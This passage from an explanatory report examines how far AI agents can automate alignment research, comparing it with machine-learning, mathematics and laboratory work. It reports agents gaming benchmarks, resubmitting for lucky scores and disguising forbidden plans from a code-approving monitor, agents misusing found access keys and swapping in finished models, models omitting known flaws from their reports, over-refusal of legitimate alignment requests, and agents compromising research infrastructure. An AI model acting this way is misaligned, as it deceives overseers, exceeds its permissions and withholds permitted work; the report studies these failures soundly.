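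The agents also worked as a team of five, so 6.4 elapsed hours is about 32 agent-hours. They would have made about 20 attempts in those 6.4 hours at the pace of a run that tries 150 methods in 48 hours. An AAR costs roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, so 32 agent-hours still cost only about $130. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea.

Choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' final figures. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 4 points, the top score would typically be about 10 points too high. An error that large would explain most of the agents' 14-point lead on deception (82% against 68%) but little of their 57-point lead on jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that the agents averaged 85% on deception over several runs, so they can repeat the result, but the score for each run is also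 that of its best attempt. Anthropic compares this 85% with the human average of 20%, which sets the agents' best attempts against all the human ones, so 82% against 68% is the fairer comparison.

Chen and colleagues accept most of these limits, and the revised summary of the study calls the human methods "one-shot". They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and better incentives. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. The numbers fit that reading because only the agents could search, which also means the comparison is weak evidence about who has better ideas.

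Human ideas didn't help the agents as starting points either. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs with one of the human ideas and told the agents to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, they also gave a team of five AARs five different human ideas. This team explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods it had narrowed to the same few approaches as the other teams.

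In April, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that different starting directions did help. One possible reason is that less has been written about weak-to-strong supervision, whereas the August agents began with a survey of methods known to work on well-studied faults. Those agents had therefore already read many human ideas, and the comparison shows only that one more added little.

### What the fixes cost

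A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell in the runs for all ten faults, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. Arithmetic scores fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and 5 in the social-bias run, while general knowledge scores mostly held steady.

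These methods passed because the check is lenient. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the untrained model's. If the untrained model follows the instructions in 75% of 200 prompts, its interval extends about 6 points each way. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two overlap until the drop reaches roughly 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline. Any one of the drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance. The study originally said that the methods preserved general capability, and the revised version says they "largely" did. Anthropic's announcement still says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong.

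Refusing harmless requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. Chen and colleagues measured this in two week-long runs, where 12 AARs tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents improved all ten in both models, and improving one rarely made another much worse. But in the smaller model's run, the method with the highest combined safety score, 48, failed the check for excessive refusals, and the best method that passed scored 22. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. The check worked because the researchers had expected this shortcut and built a measure of it before the runs.

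### Cheating

After each run, a monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning. Opus 4.8 reviewed everything the monitor flagged and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became the reported method for any fault.

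The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but it doesn't assume that future models will do the same. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A trial on Claude Opus 4.8

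In the main experiment, a strong model trained much weaker ones. Developers would more often need a current model to help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The difference in ability was small, at 156 against 158 on an Epoch AI index.

Sonnet had to address all ten faults together, and its score came from Petri instead of the public benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that made one fault significantly worse, increased unnecessary refusals or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method, which may have held it back. In a side experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents limited to plain fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, whatever data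 they used, compared with 26% for agents without that limit.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used only about 2,400 training examples. In April, the researchers had applied a method developed on small models to Claude Sonnet 4 and seen no clear improvement. This time the agent searched on the production model itself, so its method didn't have to transfer from a smaller one.

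The two scores aren't fully comparable. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, but here it was the score that Sonnet was trying to raise, and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. The early version of Opus had also already received some training on alignment-relevant data, so the 2,400 examples weren't solely responsible for the result. Chen and colleagues compare them with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3, an open model, about 125 times as many. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to produce a model that behaves well in general, and the trial measured only ten faults.

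Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer would need to know this before replacing any existing training with the agents' version. Such a test takes much longer than a 30-minute training run, as do tests for faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. The researchers therefore expect slower progress on those faults, possibly slower than progress in capabilities.

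## How automation fares in other kinds of research

Only a comparison with other fields can show whether alignment experiments are among the easiest research to automate. Agents have done well on alignment problems that people could score, but they may have done as well or better elsewhere. The closest field is machine learning research in general, where developers have tried to automate whole projects, from the idea to the written paper.

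### Papers written by AI

In 2024 researchers from Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced The AI Scientist (Lu and colleagues, 2024), the first pipeline to cover the full research cycle in machine learning. A language model invents ideas, checks how novel they are, writes and runs the code for an experiment, plots the results and writes a paper. A model then reviews the paper by the standards of a machine learning conference. The pipeline can use the review to revise the paper, or to decide which ideas enter an archive that later projects build on. It could produce hundreds of papers in a week, and its developers called them "medium-quality".

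*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version, which uses a tree search to try many variants of an experiment and continue from the most promising ones. It works in four stages: getting a basic experiment to run, tuning its settings, carrying out the main study, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) used this system for comparison and let it try at least 250 variants per project.

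Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a peer-reviewed workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the average threshold for accepting human papers, which made it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review. The other two fell below the threshold. Three papers at one workshop are a small sample, though, and workshops are easier to get into than the main conference. Reviewers also rarely rerun the experiments, so work that looks competent to them can score well even if its findings are wrong.

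There is a little evidence that the ideas can be good. One of the first system's more creative proposals concerned grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a human-led team independently published effectively the same idea months later, in more depth and with better execution. However, Jeff Clune, who pointed out the resemblance, had worked on The AI Scientist.

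Explaining results seems harder for agents than producing them. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether agents can propose the mechanism behind a set of scientific observations. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol with a library of scientific skills, scored 22.7 points below a reference explanation on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. The skills made some weaker models faster but didn't consistently improve their hypotheses.

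### Training models to be more capable

Papers are hard to grade, so researchers also test agents on parts of machine learning research that can be scored. PaperBench has agents reproduce published papers, and MLE-bench enters them in past data science competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a task much closer to the work of Anthropic's AARs. The agent has to improve a raw language model's score on one benchmark, with internet access and 10 hours on a single data-centre chip. It gets no code or training data and has to come up with its own method.

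The test covers four small open models and seven benchmarks, which makes 28 tasks. To combine the seven results, Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark *i* by

w(i) = 1 / (official(i) − untrained(i))

where "official" is the average score of the assistants that the models' own developers made from them. Official training adds 83.5 points on function calling (writing correct commands for software tools) but only 27.5 on competition maths, so a point in maths counts about three times as much. As a result, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is simply the average of the shares it closes on the seven benchmarks.

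In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 overall. The untrained models scored 7.5 and the official assistants 51.1, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap between them. It closed 89% of the gap on function calling, its best result, but only 9% on creative writing. Its overall score was not very impressive, because the untrained models scored 18.1 when they were given a few worked examples first.

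Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, which scores 4.5 untrained. The table shows each benchmark score to the nearest point.

| Agent | Overall | Function calling | Coding | School maths | Competition maths | Science | Creative writing | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Official assistant* | 44.8 | 84 | 70 | 82 | 27 | 33 | 49 | 30 |
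| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 94 | 56 | 75 | 15 | 30 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47 | 29 | 52 | 17 | 28 | 37 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0 | 59 | 76 | 19 | 16 | 28 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46 | 46 | 64 | 5 | 33 | 8 | 21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9 | 0 | 34 | 60 | 17 | 28 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap. The March figure of 36% is an average over four models, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the increase over eight months is too large for that to explain all of it. The agents also had a tiny fraction of the computing power that developers use for official post-training, which takes thousands of chip-hours.

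The comparison favours the agents in another way, because they train a separate model for each benchmark, while the official assistant has to handle all kinds of tasks. Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on function calling after an agent trained it and 67% after Google did, but the agent had optimised only for function calling. The Athanor project described earlier is stronger evidence, because its agents trained a single general assistant that roughly matched the vendor's on hidden tests.

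PostTrainBench agents cheated in similar ways to the AARs. Some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished assistant and submitted it as their own work, and others used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check whether agents had used forbidden training data or swapped models, and gave offenders the untrained model's score.

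Researchers are also training agents to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces many post-training tasks, so that a model can learn from its own attempts at them. Other groups have raised scores by giving agents more structure, such as separate steps for planning, data preparation and evaluation. But Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did worse with a fixed workflow, possibly because post-training has well-known steps, while those agents were looking for a method that nobody had described.

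### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI's most spectacular research successes have been in fields where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that people prize such problems partly because proving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Tao had more recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

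Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Claude did more as the work went on, and by the end it had far surpassed him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some of Claude's technical advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics.

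The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, and nobody yet fully understands it. Mathematicians could still confirm it within a day because it is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They also had to confirm that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no extra assumptions. Several independently written programs accepted the proof, and the two groups that led the checking declared "full confidence" in it, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports.

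In the Riemann proof, a mathematician chose the direction. A result from October on two textbook problems shows how far an agent can get without a mathematician doing so. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it must find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. For decades nobody had reduced either exponent, so computer scientists hypothesized that nobody can, and used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard too.

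Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both hypotheses with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Any reduction in the exponent, however small, is enough to refute them, but the practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n².

Claude discovered the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no further human input.

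The method saves work when multiplying two "thin" matrices, an N × D table of numbers and a D × N one, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but only a scattered N²/√D of them are needed. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole product with a fast method takes about N². Claude started from a fast method published in 1982 and left out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, which lowers the count to about N²/D^0.063. For D = 100, the three counts are roughly 10N², N² and 0.75N², but the proof then requires N to be at least 100^18.

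Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, but the identity behind the 1982 method turned out to have a convenient structure. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, noticed something similar in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which combines many ideas that people had considered but never put together. An agent that can try many combinations of known ideas with little effort has a large advantage if it can also reliably tell which ones work.

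After Anthropic shared the algorithm with them, the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. They also replaced one of Claude's arguments with published reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. Researchers had developed many reductions to show that problems were hard, and those same reductions now extend the algorithm's improvement to many problems. The two also developed a version that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute parts of three further conjectures. After the paper was finished, an Anthropic model verified the main results in Lean.

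They end with questions that no proof checker can answer, such as which hypotheses should now replace the two that failed. This is a conceptual question, much like choosing a new alignment benchmark after agents have exhausted the old one. Published successes also leave out failed attempts, so we can't use them to estimate how often a session like Claude's produces anything useful. Still, Hindustan Times reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and alignment research has nothing comparable.

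### Laboratory science

Laboratory scientists also use AI heavily, but it speeds up only some of their work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Gemini. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

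Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week lets someone do about 21% more work, since the same tasks now take 33 hours. That is useful but far from automation. The scientists also estimated the savings themselves, and they may have misjudged how long a task would have taken without AI.

The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

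A simple formula shows why a slow stage matters so much. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. Making these steps 100 times faster would make the whole project about 1.05 times faster, or 1/(0.95 + 0.0005). Blekhman also describes a laboratory, built by the start-up Capable, that can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs the drug is only one of the laboratory's six parts. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice, so most of the engineering went into the physical steps.

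A poll at a life sciences conference in London suggests that AI has had little effect on this physical work. According to R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI's value in the wet lab*, 54% of respondents said that teams working on regulatory documents benefited most from AI, and 21% named research analysis. Only 1% named the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. The published shares add up to less than 100%, so each person probably picked one area, and those who picked another may still see some value in the wet lab. AI can also improve the physical steps. In a collaboration between OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 reportedly made molecular cloning, a common procedure, 79 times more efficient.

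Scientists also question what AI gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists followed up about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and had the AI refine or evaluate it.

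### Where alignment experiments fall

The table compares these fields with the alignment experiments in Anthropic's August study, in which AARs trained measured faults out of small models.

| Field | Speed of feedback | Checkability | Physical steps | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Up to about a day for a very long formal proof | A program can check every step | None | Use of the model, sometimes for millions of tokens |
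| Capabilities experiments (post-training) | Hours | A benchmark score, usually close to the ability itself | None | About $50 for a 10-hour run, which may include several attempts |
| Alignment experiments (measured faults) | Under two hours | A benchmark score, sometimes far from the behaviour people care about | None | About $8, plus testing |
| Laboratory science | A day at best, often much longer | Repeating the experiment | Synthesis, cell cultures, animals | Materials, equipment and staff as well as AI |

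The two dollar figures are rough calculations. For PostTrainBench, one pass through all 28 tasks costs up to $840 for chips and $600 to $750 for Claude Opus 4.6. A team of five AARs tried about 150 methods in 48 hours, or 1.6 agent-hours per method at about $4 an hour, plus half an hour on a chip.

Alignment experiments of this kind are therefore clearly easier to automate than laboratory science. Training a model still takes a fixed half-hour of the 1.6 hours, so even an agent that thought and wrote code instantly could test methods only about three times as fast on the same chips. But an alignment team can rent more chips within the hour, while a laboratory that works with mice can't speed up their biology.

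Automation is further along in mathematics than in alignment because a proof stays valid however hard the agent tried to pass the check. When AARs get a higher score, someone still has to find out whether the model's behaviour improved. On deception, for example, the audits showed a much smaller improvement than the benchmarks did. A Lean proof doesn't have this problem once people agree that the formal statement expresses what they mean, but no such statement exists for honesty.

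Capabilities experiments are much more similar to empirical alignment research. In both PostTrainBench and the August study, agents train small open models on a single chip and choose their own data and methods, while an automated monitor checks for cheating. Rank and colleagues include alignment methods in their definition of post-training, and credit post-training with major gains in safety. Collecting examples, fixing crashed training runs and noticing when data are too repetitive are equally useful skills for improving function calling and for reducing sycophancy.

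For fine-tuning experiments, the only important difference between capabilities and alignment research seems to be how results are measured, but this has several consequences. Developers can compare an agent's function-calling model with a good official one, but for most alignment faults they have no finished model to compare against. They can also generate capability tasks in bulk to train agents on, because a program can grade each task, whereas training agents on alignment tasks generated this way would mostly teach them to satisfy imperfect benchmarks. Both differences fit the seven-factor forecast, in which weaker feedback accounts for most of safety research's disadvantage. Capabilities benchmarks can also mislead, as when an agent makes a model excellent at one test and little else, but a second test of the same ability will usually reveal the problem.

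In interpretability research, an agent looking for a feature that responds to Portuguese can use a score to measure its progress. But explaining why a circuit works is the same kind of problem as proposing a mechanism for scientific data, on which even GPT-5.6 Sol fell well short of the reference. Interpretability researchers can at least test a proposed explanation within minutes by changing the model's activations, while few biologists can test one in a cell that quickly.

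## What AI developers and researchers report from daily use

In Anthropic's August study, people picked the fault, checked the benchmarks and set up the scoring before any agent started work. In daily work, researchers give agents partly specified tasks, correct the agents along the way and sometimes redo the result. The leading developers now publish figures on this everyday use within their own companies. Most of these figures cover AI research as a whole, so they apply to alignment research only where the tasks are similar.

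### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that an internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and that Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

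The other account comes from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August. At the end of November he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's faster development and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also attributed much of the improvement to bets the company had made six or seven months earlier, and denied that there had been any big, sudden change.

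Both accounts could be true. AI may have made some steps much faster without speeding up the whole process, or progress might have slowed without AI. The accounts also cover different models. Kavukcuoglu was explaining the success of four, including one released in November. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking to a financial newspaper while investors were worried about Google's spending on AI, and didn't explain how the company uses self-improvement. The October finding is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers.

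The 88% figure shows that only about an eighth of changes went through without human help. It doesn't measure how much labour AI saved on the rest, because a change that needed a human might have needed one sentence of guidance or half a day of rewriting.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built a research intern, "according to our measurements". Its definition of an intern doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time or to work alone. OpenAI reported in November that, by October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI met its goal by its own definition, but a human intern who finished only a third of one-day tasks alone would need a lot of supervision.

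The September figures also show human supervision, with people intervening at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over the preceding six months. OpenAI also calculated that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as a full workday.

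The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's November report, some of them as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower tasks.

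| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

Alignment researchers would benefit a lot from agents that could build evaluation environments, and Hobbhahn expected agents to master this early. At OpenAI, however, building environments is one of the tasks agents do worst. The OpenAI figure includes environments for training more capable models, so it may not represent alignment work well. Still, it suggests that writing many scenarios for an existing test is much easier for agents than building a new environment that works.

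The tasks behind these percentages also aren't fixed, because researchers choose what to delegate. They probably try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for measuring coding, but it excludes tasks where good work is hard to tell from bad, which are common in alignment research.

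### AI's part in safety research

The most direct evidence about safety research at OpenAI comes from the Russian article, which reports that the company's safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although AI had helped carry them out. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

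This is weak evidence against ranking alignment research as easier to automate than capabilities research. It fits the earlier argument about feedback, since pre-training has an excellent metric. But post-training also has fairly good metrics, and its researchers gave the agents no more credit than the safety researchers did. People's memories of who thought of something first are also unreliable, particularly after a long exchange with an agent.

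OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. The company asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team of six with agents would match a team of ten without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. That is a generous reading of a hypothetical question, because a team that lost colleagues for three months would still have their contributions in the following years.

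At OpenAI, the documented human workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, as the company hired people and existing staff moved into this work. Growth picked up after an incident in July in which agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. The increase shows that agents have not yet made additional safety researchers unnecessary. It doesn't show that automation has failed, because a company that suddenly wants much more safety research will hire people even if agents are a great help.

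Anthropic's figures have risen faster, but they cover all of its research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, included some of them in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the research involved AI substantially. The company had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

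METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. In a longer report, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly through assisting people rather than working autonomously.

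METR based this partly on about 15 interviews and on staff surveys, in which people reported dramatic benefits. It called these reports "challenging to interpret" and relied more on benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's estimates have also been rising. Six weeks earlier, according to thezvi, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5.

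All three developers use agents heavily, yet their rates of progress have changed by very different amounts. Google DeepMind's index rose at its usual rate, and Anthropic's rose nearly twice as fast as before. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an Epoch AI index, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for frontier models since late 2024. The companies use different measures and periods, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they are a good reason not to infer the pace of research from the amount of work that agents do.

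Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and is shifting towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Tools that do this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

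Regular use in production is better evidence than a benchmark score that a tool is useful. It is weaker evidence that AI can do interpretability research, since a tool can apply a method constantly without being able to invent a new one. The team's change of direction also fits the benchmark results, in which agents found useful features far more reliably than they explained mechanisms.

### What researchers hand over and what they keep

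Alignment researchers describe a similar division of labour. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts their work into four categories and draws on second-hand accounts from several companies. Researchers increasingly give agents specified execution, such as training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer or running a standard set of benchmarks on a new model. Agents help less with open-ended technical work, such as deciding what a feature represents. Researchers still do the formalisation themselves (turning a vague worry into a question that an experiment could answer) and choose which questions matter.

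Formalisation is difficult. To test for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, a researcher has to define it precisely enough that the test would detect it and not something else. An agent can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa doesn't think it can judge which one captures the original concern. Africa expected such brainstorming to make formalisation about twice as fast, and expected no larger speedup within 18 months. Three of the five research agendas Africa was considering still lacked the right precise questions.

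Africa also predicted in March that agents would do nearly all specified execution within six to twelve months. That period isn't over, but OpenAI's October success rates are well short of that level. Anthropic had blamed its remaining difficulties on agents having too little context and too few tools. It was responding with shared documents, better software and videos of Claude at work that help people check what it did. These are ordinary engineering problems that a company can expect to make progress on.

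Refusals are an obstacle more specific to alignment. According to Africa, staff at the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude refused too many requests for help with alignment research. This is probably because researchers often need to make a model deceive someone or write a jailbreak, and such requests look much like misuse. The problem should be worse outside AI companies, because a developer can relax the restrictions for its own staff more easily than an outside researcher can get around them.

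Checking is the other job that researchers can't easily give up. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems in its work that it hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, blames reinforcement learning, which can penalise a model for pointing out faults in its own work. Researchers at OpenAI, who have much newer agents, still report something similar. TechRadar notes that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

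These accounts come from people who know the work well, but few of them measured anything. The accounts match Cotra's informal impression that safety researchers are among those who gain most from AI. They also suggest that the gain comes mostly from work that alignment researchers share with other programmers.

### Code written and software released

Programmers are a useful comparison, and there are better data on them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) covers 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. This is evidence against the fear that AI just produces more bad code. But developers can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes, and a change that isn't reverted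 may still be of little use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

The formula for a project with one fast stage gives an idea of what this gap could mean. Suppose the full 180% applies, so that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, and the whole process of producing a release becomes 1.3 times as fast. If *p* is the share of the original work that was coding, then

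1.3 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.36. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. This treats activity as if it were speed, and 180% is the top of a range, so the result is only an illustration. It nevertheless shows how a very large increase in activity can produce a modest increase in finished work without the code getting any worse.

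An alignment experiment is roughly equivalent to a pull request, and a method that developers adopt is equivalent to a release. The comparison is probably too favourable to alignment research, where mistakes are harder to notice. Faulty code often breaks something and someone reverts it, but if a truth probe has only learned to detect odd wording, nothing breaks and the result may stay in the literature for years.

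### Do more experiments mean more alignment progress?

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns that such figures are hard to interpret, partly because its computing power also grew. It expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Its agents already do a lot of coding, monitoring and technical support, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of their output.

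More experiments clearly help when researchers have a good measure of success and don't know which of many methods will work, as in both of Anthropic's AAR studies. But extra experiments can stop helping early, as they seemed to in the deception audits, and more attempts on small models didn't keep the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 from failing.

Experiments were not enough in Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the right answer. Africa reports that progress was slow even though the team was very strong and had access to automation. The researchers ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as jurors who were too likely to make the same mistakes, and they lacked benchmarks and datasets for improving their methods. An agent could have run more debates overnight, but someone first had to notice the problem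 with the jurors.

Capabilities researchers can at least check whether the extra activity is producing progress. METR could estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled because an index of benchmark scores provided a trend for comparison. Alignment researchers have no index they trust as much, partly because models may recognise behavioural tests. Because good questions and measures are scarce, Africa advises funders to stop paying for people to implement experiments and instead pay for researchers who can work out which experiments would be informative.

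## Whether automated results can be trusted as evidence of safety

Developers do alignment research partly to decide whether a new model is safe to release. If AI agents run most of the experiments, that decision will depend on the agents' results. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the decision could go disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to cause harm.

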